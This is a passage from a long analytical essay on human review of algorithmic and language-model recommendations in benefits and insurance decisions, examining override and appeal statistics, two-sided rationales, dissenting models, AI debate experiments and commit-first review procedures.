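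The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the reason was the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal was still in the news, and officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after seeing the results. If it is right, awareness can protect people from selective adherence, but nobody knows how long the protection lasts after the news coverage ends.

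These results are good evidence against the idea that people give machines special authority, but weaker evidence that people catch machines' mistakes. The experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so people who accepted most of the bad advice from both would show no automation bias by this measure. The participants also saw predictions without written reasons and made only a few decisions, with no backlog or scorecard.

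The experiments and the records are therefore compatible. A Cigna doctor with 121,000 claims to sign would probably have signed them just as quickly if a nurse had flagged them. If so, telling reviewers to be more sceptical of AI won't help much in offices like these, because they still won't have time to open the file.

### What an override rate can and can't show

When an organisation wants to show that its reviewers do more than sign, the override rate is usually the first number it can produce. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers aren't checking. Here are two invented offices with 1,000 files each and the same override rate:

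| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 4 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 16 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 196 |

The reviewers in Office A override every wrong recommendation and no right ones. Those in Office B override 2% of the right recommendations and 2% of the wrong ones, which is no better than choosing files at random. A high override rate is no easier to interpret, because reviewers could be catching a poor system's mistakes or stubbornly rejecting a good system's correct recommendations.

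The override rate is much more useful when the office has an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override only 2%, then reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation in at least 8% of all files, and in more if some of the overrides were mistaken. The office can get the estimate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendations. It can also test reviewers directly by planting errors.

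If officials must explain rejections but not acceptances, a low rejection rate partly reflects the extra work of rejecting. The same rate would be more reassuring in an office where both choices took equal work.

### What a reversal rate can and can't show

The most often quoted figure about nH Predict is a "90% error rate". The complaint bases this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

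Suppose the figure is right. It would still not be the tool's error rate, because patients choose whether to appeal. The same appeal records could come from two very different insurers, each with 1,000 denials:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong denials appealed | 72 | 72 |
| Right denials appealed | 8 | 8 |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |

At Insurer A, people with a good case are much more likely to appeal, so the appeals make the denials look worse than they are. At Insurer B, 8% of patients appeal whether or not the denial was wrong, so the appeals are representative of all denials. Someone who saw only the 80 appeals could not tell which insurer they came from.

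Figures for the whole market are better documented. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.5% of prior-authorisation denials (refusals to approve care in advance) that year, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. So of every 100 denials, about nine were overturned, two were upheld and 88 or 89 were never appealed. If the appeals were all decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

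The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but its footnote cites a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times higher. Appeals may well be rarer for small bills. Cigna expected people to appeal only 5% of PxDx denials, but patients in its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Cigna's Medicare Advantage figures come from a letter by the chair of a congressional committee, which ProPublica also reported. The chair asked whether Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates.

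The success rate of appeals also varies by type of insurance. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports success rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in federal marketplace plans. Medicare Advantage patients may get more help from hospitals in choosing which denials to contest, so the higher rate doesn't show that their insurers make the most mistakes.

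A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, so the denial was reasonable given the original file. An insurer may also give in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, as van Terheyden found when a second Cigna doctor upheld the first one's decision.

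Denial rates alone have the same weakness. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that they denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing, with individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between patients can hardly explain a range that wide, so some insurers must be much stricter than others. The range doesn't show that the strict ones are wrong. It also provides little evidence about nH Predict, because the data are from June 2024 and UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023.

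The best way around the problem is to examine a sample of denials that doesn't depend on who appealed. The same inspector general did this in an earlier audit, published in 2022. Doctors and coding experts reviewed a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a serious error rate for people who need care, but it is far below 80% or 90%. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because patients and their doctors tend to contest the denials they think they can win.

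The 13% counts the wrong denials that got past human reviewers but not those that reviewers stopped, and the audit did not examine which of them had begun as a machine's recommendation, so even this figure is not a wrong-acceptance rate. To work out how much its reviewers contribute, an insurer would have to keep each original recommendation alongside the final decision, including for claims it paid.

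## Models that argue against their own recommendations

As far as public records show, none of those systems gave reviewers an argument for a different decision. A language model can write one in seconds. If caseworkers accept a wrong refusal partly because they have read only arguments for it, reading an argument against it might prompt them to check page two of the doctor's letter.

If a model argues against every recommendation it makes, caseworkers may override more of them, whether right or wrong. When most recommendations are right, most of the extra overrides will be mistakes. To help caseworkers tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the arguments against the wrong ones have to be visibly better than the arguments against the right ones.

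### Ways to present the other side

The simplest way for a model to argue against its own recommendation is to write a two-sided rationale. Palod and colleagues used one prompt that asked for a list of reasons on each side, with up to 250 words per side.

A second model can supply the dissent instead. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) trained two models on the same data and, where their predictions differed, showed people both models' explanations side by side. The second model had reached a different answer, whereas a model that writes a two-sided rationale objects because the prompt tells it to.

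Groups can use a model as a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for groups that are choosing between applicants. The model identifies the group's current favourite, picks a rival and argues for that rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) distinguishes debate from "double consultancy", in which the judge reads both sides but neither side can respond to the other. A two-sided rationale is closer to double consultancy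 because it contains no rebuttals.

The computer scientist Tim Miller would drop the recommendation altogether. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which options to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach. In its example, a system lists several conditions that could explain a skin lesion, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against each, and the doctor makes the diagnosis.

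### One claim argued both ways

For the disability claim, a two-sided rationale might start with the case for refusing: "The doctor prescribed medication that controls the condition. The claimant walks to the shops. The file does not show a limitation lasting twelve months." The case against refusing could take very different forms:

| Kind of objection | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Token | "The condition may be more serious than the evidence suggests. Further medical evidence could support a different decision." |
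| Specific | "On page two, the doctor writes that the medication has stopped working. If so, the first ground for refusal fails. Ask the doctor how long the limitation is likely to last." |
| Built on the same error | "Medication controls the condition, but a short walk to the shops does not show that the claimant can walk further, or every day." |

The token objection would fit almost any refusal, so it gives the caseworker no information about this one. The specific objection gives the caseworker one line to check and a question to ask before deciding. The last objection makes a fair point about walking but repeats the mistaken claim that the medication works. A caseworker who reads that claim in both the recommendation and the objection may be even less likely to check it.

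The objections a model can raise depend partly on what it read. If it read the whole letter but left out page two because the prompt asked it to justify a refusal, asking for contrary evidence may get it to mention that page. If the office's software gave it only page one, no prompt will get it to report what page two says.

The objection also has to be different when the refusal is right. Suppose page two of the next file confirms that the medication works. The most useful objection would then be short: "Nothing in the file contradicts the grounds for refusal." A prompt that requires 250 words of objections discourages this answer.

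Palod and colleagues give an example in which the AI correctly solved a calculus problem, and the case against its answer listed mistakes somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half. It didn't identify an actual mistake, because there wasn't one. A careful reader could take the lack of a specific error as a sign that the answer was right, but a hurried reader might see only a long list of things that could have gone wrong.

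### Fact-checking with both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations on 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. One group saw only the claims. Four other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages; an explanation by GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model from 2022); both the passages and the explanation; or two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

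The one-sided explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table separates those claims from the rest, and gives the percentage that each group judged correctly:

| What people saw | Claims the one-sided explanation got right | Claims it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
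| Both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw both sides were 21 points more accurate than people who saw one-sided explanations when the one-sided explanation was wrong, and 14 points less accurate when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant, even with only 16 people per group.

Si and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations reduce overreliance, with a trade-off, but a signal detection analysis is less favourable. People agreed with the AI's correct verdicts 87% of the time with one-sided explanations and 73% with two-sided ones. They agreed with its wrong verdicts 65% and 44% of the time, respectively. Their ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones (d′) was therefore about 0.74 with one-sided explanations and 0.76 with two-sided ones, while their bias towards agreeing (the criterion) moved from −0.76 to −0.23. So two-sided explanations made people much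 less inclined to agree with the AI but hardly any better at telling when it was wrong. With the Wikipedia passages alone, d′ was about 0.91, although people took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

The group that saw both sides was not told the AI's recommendation, so withholding it may have caused some of the change. A caseworker would normally see the recommendation.

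If the same changes occurred in an office with 1,000 files and a model that was right 90% of the time, reviewers would catch 21 more wrong recommendations and override 126 more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than six times as much harm as a needless override. If both errors did equal harm, two-sided text would do net harm whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. The effects in a benefits office could be larger or smaller than those measured on trivia claims from 2023, but the trade-off would be similar wherever two-sided text mainly makes people more sceptical.

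When participants saw both sides and explained their decisions in their own words, 41.8% of their explanations referred to which side was more convincing. In another 26.9%, the two sides had given the same answer, although the prompts had asked for opposite ones. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000. Both sides acknowledged that there was more than one such sled, so participants correctly rejected the claim.

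GPT-3.5's failure to argue for a false claim was therefore a useful clue, but a more capable model might not fail in this way. Even GPT-3.5 sometimes made up evidence. Another false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument against the claim correctly placed Torre fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Some participants, who had two confident statements and no source to check them against, believed the false one.

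Both sides also drew on the same passages, so an opposing argument can't supply evidence that the search missed. The search had not found all the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. On those claims, the one-sided explanations were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% when the evidence was complete, and people with any kind of help also did worse.

### Does only the two-sided text help?

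In their experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues did show people the AI's answer along with the arguments for and against it, which is closer to real review. These are the results for all five groups of 25 people:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 0.16 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 |
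| Summary of the model's working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 0.54 |

The results for the full working and the summary both cast doubt on the claim that only two-sided rationales improved discernment. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Even the one-sided rationale raised d′, although it also led people to accept more wrong answers.

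The two-sided rationale had the lowest wrong-acceptance rate, 7.3 points below the answer alone, but the data are compatible with anything from a seven-point disadvantage to a 21-point advantage. Even its 11-point advantage over the one-sided rationale could be due to chance. To detect a real seven-point difference reliably, Palod and colleagues would have needed more than 700 judgments of wrong answers per group, which would have required at least 180 people instead of 25.

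Taken at face value, the results imply about the same trade-off as the fact-checking experiment. If the office with 1,000 files replaced one-sided rationales with two-sided ones, its reviewers would catch 11 more wrong recommendations but make 57 more needless overrides.

One pattern in the ratings favours the two-sided rationales. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full working helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 66.7% correctly. With two-sided rationales, they judged more answers correctly when they found the text helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%).

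Two-sided text may be less suitable for people who already know the answer. Participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 61.5% when they also saw a two-sided rationale. Few participants said this, so the difference is very uncertain, but a clever objection could plausibly lead an experienced caseworker to abandon a sound judgment.

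People don't always need an opposing argument to notice mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of an AI's prediction. Adding model-written explanations raised agreement with right predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong predictions that people recovered from rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. These results are far better than those of most experiments with one-sided explanations, probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, the condition Fok and Weld consider essential.

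### Dissent from a second model

Reingold and colleagues had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw highlights on the words in the review that supported the prediction. A third group saw those highlights plus a second model's opposite prediction and its highlights. The last group saw the first model's highlights for both "real" and "fake".

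People accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions when they saw the second model's dissent than when they saw only the supporting highlights. The dissent also worked better than two-sided highlights from one model. This suggests that people respond more to disagreement between two models than to one model presenting both sides, at least when the explanations are highlighted words rather than prose.

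Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not simply rejecting more of everything, because accuracy would then have dropped. But if people had rejected every prediction 15 percentage points more often, accuracy would have fallen 15 points on the 12 right predictions and risen 15 on the eight wrong ones, for a net loss of only three points. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small.

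A better argument for using a second model comes from the paper's later tests, which had no human participants. The first model misclassified 38 of 320 reviews, or 12%. A second model trained in the ordinary way disagreed with it on about 28 reviews, and the first was wrong on about 15 of those. So the first model had about a 55% chance of being wrong when the second disagreed, compared with 12% overall. A reviewer could learn something from the disagreement itself, without reading any explanation.

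Disagreement became a weaker sign of error when Reingold and colleagues rewarded the second model for disagreeing. It then disagreed on about 53 reviews, but the first model was wrong on only about 14 of them, or 26%. The researchers could also train a model to disagree on almost any review they chose. Such a model's disagreement is not evidence that the first model is wrong, so only the content of its dissent can be informative. The same is true of a language model told to object to every recommendation.

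An office could therefore have a second model decide each case from scratch, and show that model's reasons only when it reaches a different outcome. The office would need to be careful about cases where the second model shows no reasons, because a caseworker could easily take this as confirmation that the first model is right. The ordinary second model agreed with about 23 of the first model's 38 mistakes. Language models may share even more mistakes, since companies train them on much of the same text.

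### Devil's advocates in groups

Panels make some decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues studied the use of a devil's advocate in groups that receive help from an AI. The advocate can argue against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. The choice matters when the two differ, because if the panel has already spotted a bad recommendation, an advocate that opposes the majority will argue for that recommendation.

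Later systems mainly try to help group members who find it hard to disagree. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) uses an AI devil's advocate to make group decisions more inclusive, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies counterarguments and mediation in groups where some members have more power than others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said that when the model objected, "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion." A junior caseworker who has read page two might find it easier to speak up after the model has questioned the refusal.

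Another junior member in that study thought the extra effort was pointless if the group would reach the same decision anyway. The paper suggests that too many objections could overload a group, make its discussions unpleasant, and lead members to stop using the tool. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the member's complaint. A devil's advocate that objects to every decision also becomes predictable, and colleagues can learn to sit through its objections without considering them.

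### Debates before a human judge

Debate has the largest body of experiments with human judges. Most compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters usually assign that answer at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time.

In two early experiments, the advisers and debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used both human and AI debaters, and the AI debaters quoted less than half as much as the humans and often repeated themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most of the judges' mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

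*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued from reference sources over three rounds, and participants could ask questions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its participants judged statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

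| Experiment | Judges right with one adviser | Judges right after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers and debaters, 2023 | 74% | 84% |
| AI advisers and debaters, 2023 | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, 2024 | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before → after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before → after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better in four of the five comparisons. The 2026 result is less impressive than its 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct. It finished nine points ahead of the group with one adviser. Judging from the percentages, one group had roughly 90 people and the other 80, so that lead could be due to chance.

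After the debate, Carro and colleagues also had some people discuss the question with two language models, each assigned to one side. The participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant. When weaker language models acted as the judges, debate made some more accurate and others less accurate. An office therefore can't count on a cheaper model to judge the arguments in place of the caseworker.

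In the COVID-19 experiment, debate mainly helped people with mainstream views. With debate, 71.1% of their final answers were right, compared with about 56% with one adviser. A single adviser led them to abandon a correct answer in 22.9% of their sessions, compared with 8.6% with debate. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

### When the adviser is usually right

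An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak comparison for debate, since nobody would deploy a benefits model like that. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the results with a better adviser. People ended up agreeing with the single adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same and the adviser were right 90% of the time, people would answer about 79% of questions correctly, compared with 70% with debate. At the same rates, debate would do better only if the adviser were right less than about 70% of the time.

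Debate would still be much better for catching mistakes. People rejected only 37% of the wrong advice from a single adviser. With debate, they would reject about 70% of it, if debate works equally well whatever the model would have recommended. But they would also reject about 30% of the right advice, instead of 16%. Both figures come from arguments for assigned answers, and a model might argue more persuasively for an answer it had chosen itself.

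Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran the more realistic test. They gave 192 people four hard questions each on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model answered three of the four correctly, and people knew it was usually right. Everyone could question the model at length, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they also did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on those it got right. If the whole four-point difference came from the questions the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions would have been about 16 points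 higher.

This is the most encouraging result for two-sided text because it doesn't show the usual drawback, but it is tentative. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis, and each person saw only one wrong answer. Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had answered wrongly, but in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so those people were following the model rather than overriding it.

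*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found a similar benefit with language models as judges. One model chose an answer and defended it, either alone or against an opponent. The opponent made the judges more accurate when the chosen answer was wrong, but did not consistently improve their accuracy overall.

### Evidence without a recommendation

If the recommendation itself strongly influences reviewers, removing it might help more than arguing against it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested Miller's approach in two experiments. People who received evidence for and against each option decided more accurately and overrelied less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, though underreliance rose slightly. The drop in overreliance is consistent with Reingold's and Si's results, and in these experiments accuracy also improved.

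The system measured evidence with a method called weight of evidence, which compares how likely a fact would be if an option were right with how likely it would be if the option were wrong:

weight = log(probability of the fact if the option is right ÷ probability of the fact if the option is wrong)

Suppose letters reporting failed medication appear in 40% of files from people who are entitled to the benefit and in 5% of files from people who aren't. The ratio is eight, so such a letter is strong evidence for an award. If 50% of entitled claimants and 60% of the others walk to the shops, the ratio is about 0.8, so walking there is very weak evidence against one. The logarithm of each ratio gives the weight of that fact, and the system can add the weights of separate facts if the facts are independent.

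A prose rationale gives no such weights. "The claimant walks to the shops" and "the medication has stopped working" each take up one line, so a reader could count them as one point for each side. A benefits office would struggle to calculate reliable ratios for doctors' letters, but it could at least tell reviewers which facts would decide the case if true.

A system that presents evidence without a recommendation still influences reviewers. Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* focused more on the evidence they received than on their own background knowledge. That is good if the evidence is complete, but if the system leaves out a page that supports a claim, a caseworker may carefully weigh everything on the screen and still wrongly refuse the claim.

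Evaluative AI also eliminates most of the time savings that lead offices to use recommendations, because the caseworker has to decide every claim, including the hundreds on which a recommendation would have been right. The extra time may be worthwhile for decisions that could leave someone without an income but not for a claim over spoiled food.

### False balance and extra reading

Two equally long columns of arguments for and against a recommendation make the case look evenly divided, but that impression is usually false when the model is right 90% of the time. Brier scores from the debate experiments may reflect this problem. These scores measure how well people's stated confidence matches the outcomes, and lower scores are better.

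Hearing both sides improved the score in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, from 0.335 with one adviser to 0.231 with debate, but worsened it in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, from 0.329 to 0.376 (lower is better). The accuracy of the advice probably explains the difference. Rahman's adviser was right half the time, so doubt was appropriate, while Recchia's model was right three quarters of the time, so trusting it was usually justified. An office could reduce false balance by telling reviewers how often the model is right on similar cases, if it knows.

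The extra text also takes time to read. At 250 words a minute, Palod's two lists take two minutes at full length, and a one-sided rationale takes one. Over 1,000 files, the difference is nearly 17 hours. The debates in Carro's experiment ran to as many as 600 words, and the COVID-19 sessions averaged about 11 minutes each. The caseworker would do better to read the doctor's letter, which takes only ten minutes.

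More suggestions don't necessarily lead to better checking either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research a model's answers online for about 20 minutes each. Half also received a list of about six model-written questions to look into. For each wrong answer, experts judged at least one question on the list likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half were. The lists did not help. People with them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without them. Useful questions are easy to miss when nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

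### Writing a useful case against

These results suggest that the model's objection should be short and specific. The prompt could ask for the fact in the file that most undermines the recommendation, its page number, and which ground for the recommendation would fail if the fact is true. The caseworker can then check the fact in seconds. A supervisor can spot token objections by asking whether the same words would fit another file.

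The model should also be allowed to report that it found no objections. It would then have less reason to pad its answer with weak ones, and an objection would be informative, as disagreement between the two hotel-review models was. To reduce shared errors, the model that looks for objections should read the original file rather than the first model's summary, preferably without seeing the first rationale. Using a model from a different developer would be better still, though its errors may still not be independent of the first model's.

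An office can test the model's objections before it tests the reviewers. It could collect 100 recommendations known to be wrong and 100 known to be right, then count how many in each group receive a specific objection with a page number. If the counts are about the same, reviewers will have to use the content of the objections to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Any staff member who doesn't know the answers can check whether this is possible by trying it.

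Suppose instead that the model raises such an objection to 70 percent of its wrong recommendations and 20 percent of its right ones. In a caseload of 1,000 files with 100 wrong recommendations, it would object in 250 files, 70 of which would contain wrong recommendations. Caseworkers could read all 250 in full in about 42 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole caseload. The other 30 wrong recommendations would be among the 750 files without objections, so the office would still have to read a sample of those.

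## Other changes to the review procedure

An office can also leave the model's text alone and change how caseworkers use it. It can have them decide before they see the recommendation, hide the rationale until they ask for it, mark doubtful passages or allow more time. The costs differ widely. For an office with 1,000 files that each take ten minutes to read and decide, they would be roughly:

| Change | What it demands |
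|---|---|
| Commit-first review of every file | 167 hours of caseworkers' time |
| A 30-second wait before the recommendation appears | 8 hours of waiting |
| A standing disclaimer | Almost nothing |
| A rationale that appears only on request | Almost nothing |
| Stated uncertainty | A trustworthy estimate of the chance of error |
| A page link for every claim | Software that finds the right page, and time to open it |
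| Deciding 50 of the files without the model | 8 hours of caseworkers' time |

The 167 hours are an extra cost only if caseworkers are not reading the files now.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Much of the interest in commit-first review goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which borrowed the idea of *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where a checklist or a pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgment. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

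When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. For people in the three forcing designs, the figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), which implies that people also used the AI's good advice slightly less.

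These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they are not evidence for commit-first review in particular. Participants also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more, so an office that chooses a procedure by asking its caseworkers which they prefer may well choose the wrong one.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a less favourable trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only six physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 reported it when asked directly. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the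 final block, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who committed to an answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Neely gives no margin of error for that difference, and with 48 physicians it must be wide, so there is too little evidence to conclude that committing first does harm. But the trial does count against the expectation that the procedure works when a system fails, because the system in this trial failed completely.

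One possible reason is that the physicians' first judgments were poor. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, and a physician misled by them would have committed to a wrong answer and then seen the AI give the same answer. This is a guess, but the same thing could easily happen in the benefits office, because committing first makes a caseworker's judgment independent of the model's without making it better informed. A caseworker who reads only page one of the doctor's letter will commit to refusing the claim, then see three paragraphs that support the refusal.

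The order also matters less, or matters in the other direction, when the model is more accurate than the reviewer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so these doctors had good reason to follow it.

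Commit-first review should therefore help most when the reviewer knows something the model has missed and keeps relying on it. Buçinca's participants could often identify the right ingredient themselves. In the dermatology experiment, where physicians rarely knew the diagnosis, the order hardly affected final accuracy. This account doesn't fully explain the heart-sound trial, because it depends on the guess about the physicians' first judgments.

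Everett and colleagues also found a fault that an office could easily reproduce. Doctors who made their diagnoses first typed them into the system, which was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI went first. The reviewer's first judgment therefore has to stay hidden from the model, because agreement from a model that has seen it is very weak evidence that the judgment is correct.

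A recorded first judgment is useful even if it doesn't improve the caseworker's final decision. If the caseworker and the model are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 files, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 180 files. Those will include 90 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations. The office could send all 180 to a second caseworker instead of letting the first one defer to the model. Fewer than 90 would be caught this way if the caseworker and the model made the same errors, for example because both relied on page one.

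### Disclaimers and stated uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested cheaper changes on 400 people who had all committed first. Participants answered two hard LSAT questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. The advice was right half the time. One group saw it unaltered. Another also saw a reminder to verify the information. A third saw coloured highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument for an answer that the model did not name. The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the model's:

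| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Argument without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People who committed to an answer first still switched to unaltered wrong advice more than half the time, although some of them switched from one wrong answer to another. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each significantly reduced overreliance, but people also followed right advice less often, by 14 and 8 points respectively. Those drops could be due to chance. If they are real, highlighting would lower accuracy in an office with two possible outcomes whenever more than 56% of the recommendations that caseworkers initially disagreed with were right.

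When Mishra and colleagues compared the simplest and richest versions of their used-car advice, each extra point of right verdicts accepted came with 0.88 points fewer wrong verdicts overridden. This is close to the one-for-one trade-off expected if people simply agreed more with everything. Bo's highlighting had a similar trade-off in the opposite direction, reducing overreliance by 18 points but increasing underreliance by 14.

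The disclaimer did better, since people who saw it followed more right advice and less wrong advice. But the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions on several measures, and the disclaimer's improvement in the balance between the two rates only just reached statistical significance. The improvement did not recur in a second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times, whereas a caseworker would see it thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

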